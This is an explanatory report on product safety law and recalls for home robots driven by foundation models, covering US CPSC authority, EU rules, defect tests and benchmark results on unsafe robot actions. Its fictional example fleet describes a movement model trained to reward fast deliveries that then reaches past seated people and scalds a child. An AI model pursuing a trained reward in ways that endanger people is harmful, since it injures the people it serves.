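# Product safety law and recalls for home robots driven by foundation models

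## Home robots and product safety law: the basics

A home robot is a machine that moves around a private home and handles things such as doors, cups and laundry. Robot vacuum cleaners have done a small part of this for more than twenty years, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote by hand. The humanoid robots that companies began offering to households in late 2025 use a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) to generate their movements. The maker can change that model after the sale through an over-the-air update, which sends new software or new model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) to the robot over the internet.

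Product safety law requires companies to sell reasonably safe products and to act when one turns out to be dangerous. Legislators designed it around products like cribs, toasters and power tools, which change little after they leave the factory. It is a poor fit for a robot that behaves differently every month, and how poor depends on which parts of the robot its foundation model controls.

### From an instruction to a movement

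The example here is NEO, a humanoid robot from the California company 1X. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) lists the robot's main sensors as two fisheye cameras that record 90 frames a second, microphones that detect the direction of a voice, and motion sensors. These send data to an onboard computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Thor. Other makers add touch sensors and extra cameras. Figure, also based in California, puts a camera in each palm of its Figure 03 so that the model still receives images when the robot reaches into a cabinet and its arm blocks the main cameras.

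Suppose the owner of a NEO robot says "bring me my tea". According to Humanoid.guide's *1X NEO*, a built-in language model handles the conversation, and a model called Redwood produces the movements of the arms, hands and legs. Redwood is a vision-language-action model, a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It has about 160 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot. About five times a second, it takes in the latest images and outputs the next stretch of movement. A hand travelling at one metre a second covers about 20 centimetres between outputs. During that time, robots of this kind use much faster and simpler motor controllers to keep the joints on the commanded path and the robot upright.

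All this runs in a loop. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) defines the whole class of such systems by their "continuous feedback" with the physical world. This feedback matters for safety because each movement changes what the cameras record next, so a small error early in a reach can grow into a large one by the end.

In some robots, a planner, usually a language model, breaks the request into steps (go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, come back, hand it over) and calls a separately trained skill for each. If something goes wrong, an investigator can at least see from the planner's log which skill was running. A single model that turns images directly into movements may leave no such intermediate record, only the images and the motor commands. A robot's design can also change after its maker advertises it. 1X has since announced a "World Model",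 which predicts how a scene will unfold and from which NEO can generate its actions, so the first NEO to reach a customer may work differently from the one that customer ordered.

A careful maker places a safety-rated control layer between the model and the motors. This layer is simple, separately tested hardware and software that limits force, speed or movement whatever the model commands. If the model commands a fast swing of the arm, the layer caps the speed. If a joint meets more resistance than it should, the layer stops it. Engineers can test the layer thoroughly because it does so little. But because it is so simple, it usually works on speeds, forces and distances, and has no information about what the robot is carrying.

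It is hard to tell from 1X's publicity how far NEO has such a strict layer. 1X says that AI on the Jetson Thor serves "safety-critical functions" along with perception and reasoning, which suggests that at least some of the protection shares a computer with the learned model. The company also relies on NEO's body for safety. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, describes a soft polymer shell, cable-driven joints and a weight of 30 kilograms, about half that of competing robots. 1X chose this design so that NEO would pose no danger to children and pets. Despite its low weight, NEO can lift about 70 kilograms, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

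Makers tend to run the movement model on board because a robot holding a cup cannot wait for a distant server to respond or for Wi-Fi to reconnect. NEO's Redwood works this way, and The Robot Report noted that Helix, Figure's vision-language-action model, also ran on board the earlier Figure 02. Work that can wait, such as training new models, storing logs, and preparing updates, suits the cloud.

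A person can also control the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. 1X sells this as "Expert Mode", for chores that NEO has not learned. According to Компьютерра, the owner picks a task and a time in an app, an operator in a virtual-reality headset sees the home through the robot's cameras and does the job with its hands, and the recording becomes training material. The operator needs the owner's permission for each session. Owners can blur people in the picture and close off rooms, and a ring on the robot's head lights up while someone is connected. Operators may do a large share of the work at first. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO in 2025, a teleoperator performed every chore she saw. Anyone investigating an injury will therefore need to establish early on whether the model or a 1X employee was moving the arm.

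### What an update can replace

Nearly all the software in this chain can change after the sale, including the language model, the movement model, the planner and its skills, the app, the rules about which rooms are closed, and often the motor controllers' software. At two bytes per parameter, a model of Redwood's size is about 320 megabytes, which takes a few minutes to download on an ordinary home connection. The motors, padding, cameras and any hard-wired emergency stop stay the same. The maker can lock the software in the safety-rated control layer at the factory, or allow updates and retest it for each one.

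Buyers are also paying for software updates. When 1X launched its NEO robot, The Robot Report wrote that it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. 1X says NEO will gain abilities with every update.

Lawyers sometimes describe a neural network that "rewrites itself" as it interacts with its surroundings, as in an article that Mondaq republished from *CLM Magazine*. A robot could in principle work like that, but the process 1X has described looks more like a cycle in which homes supply data, the company trains on it and then releases a new version. The difference matters for the law because engineers can test a numbered version that runs on thousands of robots, and regulators can refer to it. Both would be much harder with ten thousand robots that had each changed in its own way.

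### Who has one in December 2026

Very few people, and perhaps nobody who paid for a robot that does the chores.

1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025 and says it took 10,000 in five days. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Customers can pre-order with a refundable $200 deposit, according to 1X's *NEO* page. If all 10,000 paid only the deposit, 1X holds about $2 million for robots priced at $200 million in total.

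On 30 April 2026 1X announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale manufacture of its NEO robot, with a planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year and a target of more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. It also said that the robots then being made were going first to its own staff, for development and for tests in homes, which Oitzman (2026) confirmed a week later in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*. On 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming", and the chief executive's promise of deliveries this year had not yet been met. There appears to be no public report since then of a NEO in a paying customer's home. The evidence does not yet support Компьютерра's headline, which translates as "humanoids have finally come into flats", or the Mondaq article's reference to consumer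 products in homes today.

Figure 03 is at an earlier commercial stage. Figure made its thousandth unit this autumn, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, but none is on sale to consumers. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that sales would follow only once Figure has shown the robot to be safe and reliable, and that households would probably lease it. It also reports Figure's September claim that a robot running Helix 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) across 30 homes in which it had not trained. Nobody outside the company has checked its home demonstrations. The success rate is also a poor guide to danger, since a robot can fail by standing still or by dropping a pan. In a November 2025 lawsuit, Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleged that the company had dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong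 enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has yet tried the claims.

Tesla's Optimus is further from home use. According to Mondaq, Tesla has described the programme as mainly "learning and data collection" and plans to place robots outside its own factories by late 2026. In November, Elon Musk was still promising an authentic demonstration within a month or two.

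The Unitree R1, from China, costs $4,900, and buyers have been receiving it since around the end of 2025. Some R1s are surely in private homes. However, the R1 is more a platform for developers and enthusiasts than a household helper, and most owners of cheap humanoids seem to want that kind of platform. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, of which only a few thousand do actual work. Most of the rest served as entertainment, according to the report.

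There is almost no injury data on foundation-model robots doing chores for paying households. The closest substitute is data on cars, whose makers have sent out safety-relevant software updates for years.

### Duties before and after sale

Most household goods, unlike medicines and airliners, go on sale without an official approving the design. The maker has to work out how the product could hurt someone, remove or guard against those hazards, warn about any that remain, and meet any mandatory standard that applies. EU law imposes a general duty to sell only safe consumer products and requires documents showing that they are safe. In the United States, many products have no specific mandatory standard, and makers take care before sale largely because of voluntary standards, pressure from retailers and insurers, and fear of the consequences of selling an unsafe product.

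After the sale, the maker must monitor complaints and accidents, report serious hazards to the authorities, and take corrective action. Corrective action is any step that removes a hazard from products people already own, such as a warning, repair, replacement, refund, or recall.

The American regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency. Its authority depends on the legal definition of a consumer product. The EU has separate market surveillance authorities in each member state rather than a single regulator. These authorities can take a product off the shelf, test it, demand the maker's documents, and order it withdrawn or recalled. They also pass alerts to one another.

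### The example fleet

A fictional example makes these duties easier to follow. A company has sold 10,000 home robots, about as many as 1X took in pre-orders. Each robot is active three hours a day, so the fleet runs for 30,000 robot-hours a day (one robot-hour is one robot active for one hour). Every month the company sends every robot a new version of the movement model.

One of these updates makes the robots faster at fetching. In training, the company gave higher scores to quicker deliveries, and the quickest route to a table often passes close to the people sitting at it. The robots used to go around people's chairs, but after the update they reach past their shoulders. Over the following weeks, owners report contacts, most of them trivial, such as a bumped elbow or a brushed head. In one home, the robot is carrying a hot drink when its arm touches a child, and the drink spills and burns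 her. No operator is connected at the time, and the touch is too gentle to trigger the safety-rated control layer, which limits force and speed.

Almost no household could have noticed a pattern on its own. If the new version causes one contact in every 100,000 robot-hours, a family that uses its robot three hours a day would wait about 91 years for the first, while the whole fleet would produce one every three or four days. The company's evidence is also limited, because each version runs for only about 900,000 robot-hours before the next one replaces it.

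### The regulator and the lawsuit

The burned child's parents can sue. In the United States, they would argue one or more of the three theories that Mondaq sets out: that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that this particular robot was faulty when it left the factory, or that the company failed to warn them. They would have to show that the fault caused the burn, and if they won, they would get money. A court would not normally order the company to change the other 9,999 robots, although the prospect of similar claims over those robots might persuade the company to do so.

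The CPSC, or a market surveillance authority if the robots were in Europe, starts by looking at all the robots in use. It can act before anyone is hurt, because it considers whether the product is hazardous enough to need correcting. It aims to remove the hazard from every home, and it does not compensate the parents. The bumped elbows, though too minor for a lawsuit, are valuable evidence to a regulator.

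The CPSC's general powers over hazardous household products apply to home robots, because those powers do not depend on how a product works inside. The Mondaq article, written by a litigator, argues that no coherent US regulatory framework governs home robots. This is fair if it refers to rules written specifically for humanoids, but it goes too far if it means that regulators have no authority over home robots.

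Both routes need much the same evidence. The article lists the robot's decision logs, its sensor data from the moment of the injury, and the exact version of the model that was running. In the example fleet, that version may be gone from all 10,000 robots within a month of the burn. Unless the company has kept a copy, neither the parents' expert nor the regulator's engineers can run it again.

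## Which laws cover the robot and the model that drives it

In the United States, one statute determines whether the main product safety regulator can act on a home robot. In the European Union, at least six laws could apply, and it is unclear whether the one with the most detailed rules on robots covers a laundry-folding robot.

### The American definition of a consumer product

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) gives the CPSC its authority. It defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use or enjoyment at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise". The Act excludes several kinds of product that have their own laws, including cars, aircraft, drugs, medical devices and food. A robot marketed for lifting patients out of bed might be a medical device, which the Food and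 Drug Administration regulates. The Act also excludes articles that companies do not customarily make or sell for consumers, such as a factory welding arm that a hobbyist installs in a garage.

A NEO robot that a family buys fits the definition easily. So does a rented one, because the Act covers products for a consumer's personal use as well as those for sale. The Unitree R1 is a less clear case because many of its buyers are developers. But anyone can order one, and the CPSC would have a good argument that Unitree customarily sells it to consumers.

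The model weights on the robot's computer are probably a "component part", though a company could argue that a file of numbers doesn't qualify because Congress was thinking of solid objects in 1972. This question matters little while the weights are on the robot, whether they came with it or arrived in a later update, because the CPSC can act on the robot as a whole, including the way it moves.

If a robot's planner runs in another company's data centre, the CPSC would struggle to treat the server as a consumer product, because nobody sells it to a consumer or puts it in a home. The CPSC could still act against the robot that carries out the planner's instructions. Moving a model to the cloud may shield the cloud company, but it does not shield the robot's maker.

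The Act covers articles, and a remote operator is a person providing a service, but the robot's controls are still part of the product. If a half-second video delay makes the operator swing the arm into a child, the CPSC can treat the delay as a fault in the robot. If the controls work well and the operator is careless, the injury looks more like a matter for a negligence lawsuit. Many accidents would probably involve both faulty controls and a careless operator.

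### How the CPSC sees AI

CPSC staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute gives the agency power over AI specifically, but that its general authority extends to consumer products containing AI. According to a notice in the report, the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted it, so it is only the staff's opinion, though it is hard to see how the commissioners could have disagreed on this point.

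The staff proposed four screening questions:

- Does the product have AI or machine-learning components?
- What can those components do?
- How could they affect consumers, given foreseeable interactions?
- When the AI learns, is the next version still safe and reliable?

An engineer could answer the first two questions about a humanoid from the maker's website. The last question matters most for the example fleet, where an update brought the robots closer to people. The staff wanted to measure such changes against preset limits. For example, testing against a minimum distance between a hot drink and a seated person would have caught the faulty version before release.

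The CPSC staff worked out how to answer only the first question in practice, which was whether a product contains AI. Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote the detection method for them. Five years later, Ingold (2026) found in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that the CPSC had not finalised any mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI.

In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a speech to toy makers on 16 February, Feldman (2026) said that the CPSC's mission has always concerned physical injury. He thinks its authority does not cover mental, emotional or psychological harm, or physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". A proximate cause is one close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to it.

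Under this limit, the CPSC might be able to act on only some of the injuries caused by a single fault. Suppose the robot's language model wrongly concludes that a pan has cooled. If the robot hands the pan to a child, the burn comes from the product's operation and the CPSC can act. If the robot instead tells the child that the pan is safe to pick up, Feldman would probably attribute the same burn to what the robot said, which he regards as outside the agency's remit.

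Feldman's limit is an interpretation, and a later chairman could drop it. The Act defines a "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, without using the word "physical". Still, the speech is a good guide to what the agency will pursue for now. Feldman also said that the CPSC has "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over physical hazards in toys with AI. That authority comes from the same Act, so his reasoning should also apply to a robot's arm.

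### Six European laws

Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), a law firm overview, identifies at least five overlapping sets of EU rules for consumer robots, including one on compensation. Six laws affect whether a company may sell a home robot and what it must do afterwards.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Safety of consumer products where no more specific EU law deals with the risk | Since 13 December 2024 |
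| Machinery Regulation | Hazards from moving machines, including some safety functions that use machine learning | From 20 January 2027, replacing the Machinery Directive |
| Radio Equipment Directive | Safety, radio use and some cybersecurity for products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Now |
| Low Voltage Directive | Safety of electrical equipment within set voltage limits and without a radio, such as a separate charger | Now |
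| AI Act | Duties for "high-risk" AI systems and for general-purpose AI models | In stages until 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protection of connected products and software against hacking | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

The General Product Safety Regulation applies where more specific EU laws do not. It covers products supplied free of charge or as part of a service, so a rented robot counts. It also covers products that consumers are likely to use even if the maker did not intend them to, which makes it clearer than under the American test that the Unitree R1 is covered. According to Osborne Clarke, the robot must stay safe throughout its intended lifespan.

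The Cyber Resilience Act matters if a stranger takes control of the robot through a security hole, but it does little about a robot that spills tea because of its training. The Act treats remote data processing as part of the product if the maker is responsible for it and the robot needs it to perform one of its functions. A maker therefore cannot leave its own cloud planner out of the security assessment.

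### Is a home robot a household appliance?

The Machinery Regulation is the law most clearly written with modern robots in mind. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024), an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, highlights its treatment of autonomy, of "self-evolving behaviour" and of contact between people and robots. Osborne Clarke writes as if it will cover consumer robots in general. (The firm gives the starting date as 14 January 2027, but IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports a correction that moved it to 20 January.)

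The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the low-voltage or radio rules. A robot that receives its updates over Wi-Fi falls under the radio rules, so whether the Machinery Regulation covers it depends on whether it counts as a "household appliance", a term the Regulation does not define.

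The plain meaning of "household appliance" favours applying the exclusion to home robots. The European Commission's guide to the old Machinery Directive explained the term by housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly fits, and a humanoid sold to fold laundry and load the dishwasher seems to fit too. The counterargument is that legislators were thinking of washing machines and food mixers, whereas a machine that walks among children and can lift 70 kilograms has hazards much closer to those of an industrial robot.

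Past practice is a weak guide to which laws apply. EGMF's *Robotic Mowers*, a guide from the garden machinery industry, lists both machinery and radio rules for robot lawnmowers, but these robots don't do housework. A closer precedent is Mornine, a humanoid from AiMOGA Robotics. Van der Hoeven's *AiMOGA Humanoid Robot Receives CE Certification for Hardware and Software* reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified it under both sets of rules. But the machinery certificate was for the old Directive, which excludes household appliances only if they fall under the low-voltage rules. Adding Wi-Fi moves an appliance from the low-voltage rules to the radio rules, so on a literal reading it also brings the appliance back under machinery law. The new Regulation closes this gap by also excluding household appliances that fall under the radio rules. A home robot with Wi-Fi that is covered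 by machinery law today may therefore fall outside it from 20 January 2027.

Official guidance may help. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April a group, with a subgroup on AI, was still drafting the guide to the new Regulation. The Commission confirmed that the guide would not be binding.

Based on the text alone, a robot sold for housework is probably a household appliance, which would exclude it from the machinery requirements. A cautious maker would meet them anyway, because a court might disagree after thousands of robots had been sold. If the exclusion applies, the radio rules and the General Product Safety Regulation still require the robot to be safe, but they give far less detail on how to make a moving robot safe around people.

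### Is it high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's heaviest duties, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product. That law must also require a third party to assess the product.

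The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, changed both conditions in July 2026. A safety component is now an AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

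A movement model for a robot that carries hot tea probably meets this test, even if its maker describes it as a convenience. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, classify AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. They don't classify AI that schedules the heating as a safety component, because its failure would only mean a cold house or a larger bill.

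The example fleet is a slightly harder case. Its movement model did what the company had trained it to do, so the company could argue that nothing had failed. But the draft guidelines count incorrect outputs and unstable performance as failures, so a regulator could reply that a path that takes a hot drink past a child's shoulder is an incorrect output.

A home robot is probably not high-risk, because it is unlikely to meet the requirement for third-party assessment. If it is a household appliance, the relevant Annex I law is the Radio Equipment Directive, which lets the maker assess the robot's physical safety itself. The maker needs a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products) only for matters such as radio use or cybersecurity, and only if it has not fully applied the recognised standards. Under the July amendment, a third-party assessment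 required solely for risks other than health and safety does not make a product high-risk. The draft guidelines had already predicted that many smart home appliances would fall outside the high-risk class.

If the robot is a machine, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess any system with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure safety. This requirement would probably not apply to a movement model that works behind a separate safety-rated control layer with fixed rules. It might apply to a learned model that detects people and stops the arm, and to the AI that 1X says performs "safety-critical functions" on NEO. However, 1X could argue that a model does not evolve by itself if it changes only when the company releases a new version.

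These rules give makers a reason to keep learned models out of the safety layer, which is good engineering. But they don't require an outside assessment of the movement model, which caused the burn in the example fleet.

A maker cannot avoid the high-risk class just by choosing to assess its own product. A law may require a notified body to assess a product unless the maker has applied recognised standards. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, explains that applying those standards does not change the product's classification.

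The digital omnibus also changed the rules for high-risk machines, so that most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These include record-keeping, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, and cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

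For high-risk AI in other Annex I products, the AI Act's own duties also start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the date Osborne Clarke gave in March. Duties for a separate list of sensitive AI uses start on 2 December 2027. The list includes emotion recognition, so a companion robot designed to infer its owner's mood could be high-risk even if the AI that controls its arms is not. If the first unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly. A robot that gets a new movement model every month could lose that exemption quickly.

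### When another company supplies the model

Suppose the company that builds the example fleet buys the movement model from an AI developer. The developer rewarded the model for quick deliveries during training and never told the robot company.

In the United States, the robot company is a manufacturer because the Consumer Product Safety Act counts assembling a product as manufacturing it. The Act also counts importers as manufacturers, so the CPSC has an American company to pursue if a foreign robot is dangerous. It is less clear whether the model's developer is a manufacturer. The Act's definition of a consumer product includes component parts, so on a literal reading a company that makes model weights for home robots could be a manufacturer, though it would surely contest this. The CPSC would probably start with the robot company anyway, because that company has the customers' addresses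 and can send an update.

Under EU law, the manufacturer is generally the company that makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name, which here is again the robot company. A supplier takes on a manufacturer's duties only if what it sells is itself a regulated product. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, certain software can count as such a product under the Machinery Regulation, so a developer selling a stand-alone collision-avoidance system might be its manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act can also apply to software that a developer sells separately.

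The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Under the July amendment, breaches of this rule can lead to fines. But the rule will probably not cover home robots. If the robot is a household appliance, it is probably not high-risk. If it is a high-risk machine, the rule no longer applies directly, and legislators did not include the rule among those that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation.

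Whatever the risk class, the AI Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The large language model that handles a robot's conversation probably counts as general-purpose, but a small model that only produces movements, such as Redwood, probably does not. The robot company may therefore have a legal right to documentation only for the language model. It would have to secure documentation for the movement model, including what the developer rewarded in training, through its contract with the developer.

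### Is software a product in American courts?

The burned child's parents might also want to sue the developer, especially if the robot company has gone bankrupt. The litigator's article on Mondaq, first published in CLM magazine, lists the hardware maker, the model developer, the integrator and even the owner as possible defendants, and treats the choice between them as unsettled. If the model counts as a product, the parents may be able to win by proving that it was defective. Otherwise, they would usually have to prove that the developer was careless, which is harder when the evidence is in the developer's training records.

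American courts have traditionally reserved product liability for tangible things. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. She did so only to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. It was an early ruling by one trial court on unproven allegations, but a model developer for home robots has good reason to worry about it, because a robot's movement is much easier to separate from the expression of ideas than a chatbot's replies are.

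In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. The EU has already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

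## When learned behaviour counts as a defect

Nothing broke in the example fleet, and the robot that burned the child moved as it had learned to in training. The CPSC has no mandatory rule on how such a robot may move, so it can order a remedy only if this behaviour is a defect. A European authority would have to decide whether the robot is still a "safe product".

### The American test

The Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) order corrective action against a substantial product hazard. Where no mandatory rule applies, such a hazard is a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Under the CPSC's (2019) rule interpreting the Act, the test is first whether there is a defect, and then whether the risk it creates is substantial.

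The first step uses the dictionary definition of a defect, a "fault, flaw, or irregularity" that makes a product weak, stops it from working or leaves it unfit for its purpose. A defect can come from a production error, but a product made exactly as designed can also be defective if the design presents a risk of injury. The rule gives the example of a kite made of conductive material, which can electrocute someone when it tangles in a power line. The kite has a design defect even though the material also contributes to its beauty. So it would not help the company much to argue that the model did what it was trained to do.

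The CPSC's closest example to a neural network is an exhaust fan for home garages. The maker advertises that the fan switches on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but it doesn't, and nobody knows why. The CPSC still regards the fan as defective because users rely on it to remove the fumes. By the same logic, an investigator would not have to find what in a robot's movement model caused a burn.

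A risk of injury is not always a defect, however. A knife can badly injure someone, but it has to be sharp to be useful, so its sharpness doesn't count as one. To tell the kite from the knife, the CPSC weighs a list of factors. The main ones apply to the example fleet as follows:

| Factor | The example fleet after the update |
|---|---|
| Usefulness and necessity | Drinks arrive a few seconds sooner |
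| Nature of the risk | Many harmless bumps and an occasional scald |
| People exposed | Everyone in the home, including small children and guests |
| Obviousness of the risk | Low, because the robots used to go around people |
| Warnings and instructions | Little help, because the robot approaches the child |
| Misuse | None, because fetching drinks is what the robot is for |

The CPSC also considers its own experience and court decisions, including those on product liability. On these facts it would probably find a defect.

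The second step is to decide whether the risk is substantial, because of the pattern of defect, the number of defective products, the severity of the risk or some other reason. Any one of these can be enough. "Pattern" covers where the defect comes from and the conditions in which it appears. Here the defect comes from the training of one version and appears when someone sits near the shortest path. The number of defective products is 10,000 because a bad update affects every robot that installs it, unlike a bad weld, which may affect only one batch.

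A risk is severe if the possible injury is serious, likely, or both. At one contact per 100,000 robot-hours, the fleet would produce about 110 contacts a year. If one in 50 of them spilled a hot drink on someone, there would be about two scalds a year in 10,000 homes. Even at that low rate, the CPSC could reasonably find a substantial product hazard, because a burn to a child is serious enough that it doesn't also have to be likely.

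All this applies only to the CPSC's own enforcement. A jury in the parents' lawsuit would use the product liability law of its state.

### The European test

The EU test is broader and does not require a defect. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, divides consumer products into safe and dangerous ones. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents either no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", provided those risks are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. Every other product is dangerous. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

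Article 6 lists what to consider in the assessment. The list includes the people who use the product, especially children, older people and people with disabilities. It also includes the effect of separate items meant to "determine, change or complete" how the product works, which probably covers a planner in the cloud and a downloaded update. Where the nature of the product requires it, the assessment must also cover its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The article therefore requires a company to examine what its robots have learned, but sets no threshold for how much bad behaviour is too much.

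The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the self-learning capabilities of electrical appliances as an example of what more specific EU laws may leave to the General Product Safety Regulation. The same is probably true of a home robot covered by the radio rules. Unlike Feldman, the Commission also counts risks to mental health.

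The European test puts more of the burden on the company. If no recognised standard covers a risk, the company has to show how it removed or reduced that risk. It must also take precautions when there is reason to doubt that the product is safe. In the example fleet, the company would have to explain why reaching past a child with hot tea is one of the minimum risks of fetching tea, when last month's version fetched tea without doing so.

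### A fault with no faulty part

In a survey, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe a vision-language-action model as a conditional probability distribution, which in simplified form is

π(a | o, l)

A home robot's foundation model assigns a probability to each possible action, given the instruction and the camera images and joint readings so far. Most such models learn these probabilities by imitating demonstrations. Traditional robots have separate modules for perception, planning and control, so an engineer can sometimes trace an accident to one of them, such as a perception module that misjudged a distance. When one network does all three, there may be no single part to blame or replace.

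The robot can also act differently in scenes that look the same to a person, because a shadow or a moved cup changes o and therefore the probabilities. Some models start each movement from random noise, so even identical images can lead to different movements. Training makes bad movements rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so every version will fail at some rate.

The exhaust fan example suggests that American law can deal with the missing part. Deciding which failures count as defects is harder when every version fails sometimes.

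### How these robots fail without provocation

There is almost no injury data from homes, so the evidence comes from simulators and laboratories. Robot researchers have mostly counted successes, but a robot can cause damage while completing a task. *SafeCasa* (2026), a household benchmark, therefore classifies both successes and failures as safe or unsafe.

Models often complete tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked each run against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object, and 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot did not need to move. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop runs, yet 18–28% of those models' runs broke at least one limit. In the kitchen, 38–56% of successful runs did. Models that succeeded more often were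 not reliably safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest kitchen success rate, at 82%, but ranked sixth out of nine for safety.

These figures don't measure injuries, because the scenes contain no people and pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres counts as breaking a limit. On one task, moving something from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit, so the problem there may be the task or the limits rather than the models.

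*RedVLA* (2026) reports a test of two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, on real robot arms. The arms followed harmless instructions, such as putting a pear on a bowl, with a success rate above 90%. The researchers then placed a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path. The arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. The researchers designed these scenes to cause trouble, but the instructions were harmless and cups are common obstacles in kitchens.

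In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that recognises a danger will also avoid it. They built 91 simulated scenes in which carrying out the instruction causes harm, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path. Twelve general-purpose models controlled a robot arm by calling motion commands. When only asked about the risk, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When controlling the arm, the models caused harm in 37.4% of episodes overall. GPT-6 Astra recognised the danger to the cat and planned to keep clear of it, but hit it with the door.

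Some scenes used plainly harmful instructions, such as to put a knife on a baby, which are closer to misuse. But the models did worst in the 34 scenes where the request was ordinary and only the image showed the danger: they caused harm in 49.7% of those episodes.

Chang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, which almost never held back from a dangerous task. They caused less harm, mostly because they could rarely do the tasks. Further training on harmless demonstrations made three of them more capable and more harmful. The harm rate of π0.5 rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. An update that teaches a home robot new chores could also make it more harmful.

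The simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so "harm" here means reaching a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. The researchers also designed every hazardous scene so that completing the task would cause harm. The percentages are good evidence that a model can identify a danger and still act unsafely, but these limits mean they can't be used to estimate how often a robot would hurt someone in ordinary use.

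### An accident without a collision

A safety-rated control layer could make some of these accidents less harmful, for instance by limiting how hard the robot pushes a door. It would not help in a case from *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley.

An owner asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot moves the lamp slowly and keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. Limits on speed, or on the distance between arm and pitcher, would not prevent this. Dragging a two-kilogram pitcher across a smooth table takes perhaps 10 newtons, a twentieth of the contact limit that Fan and colleagues used. A force limit low enough to prevent the accident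 might also keep the robot from lifting the lamp.

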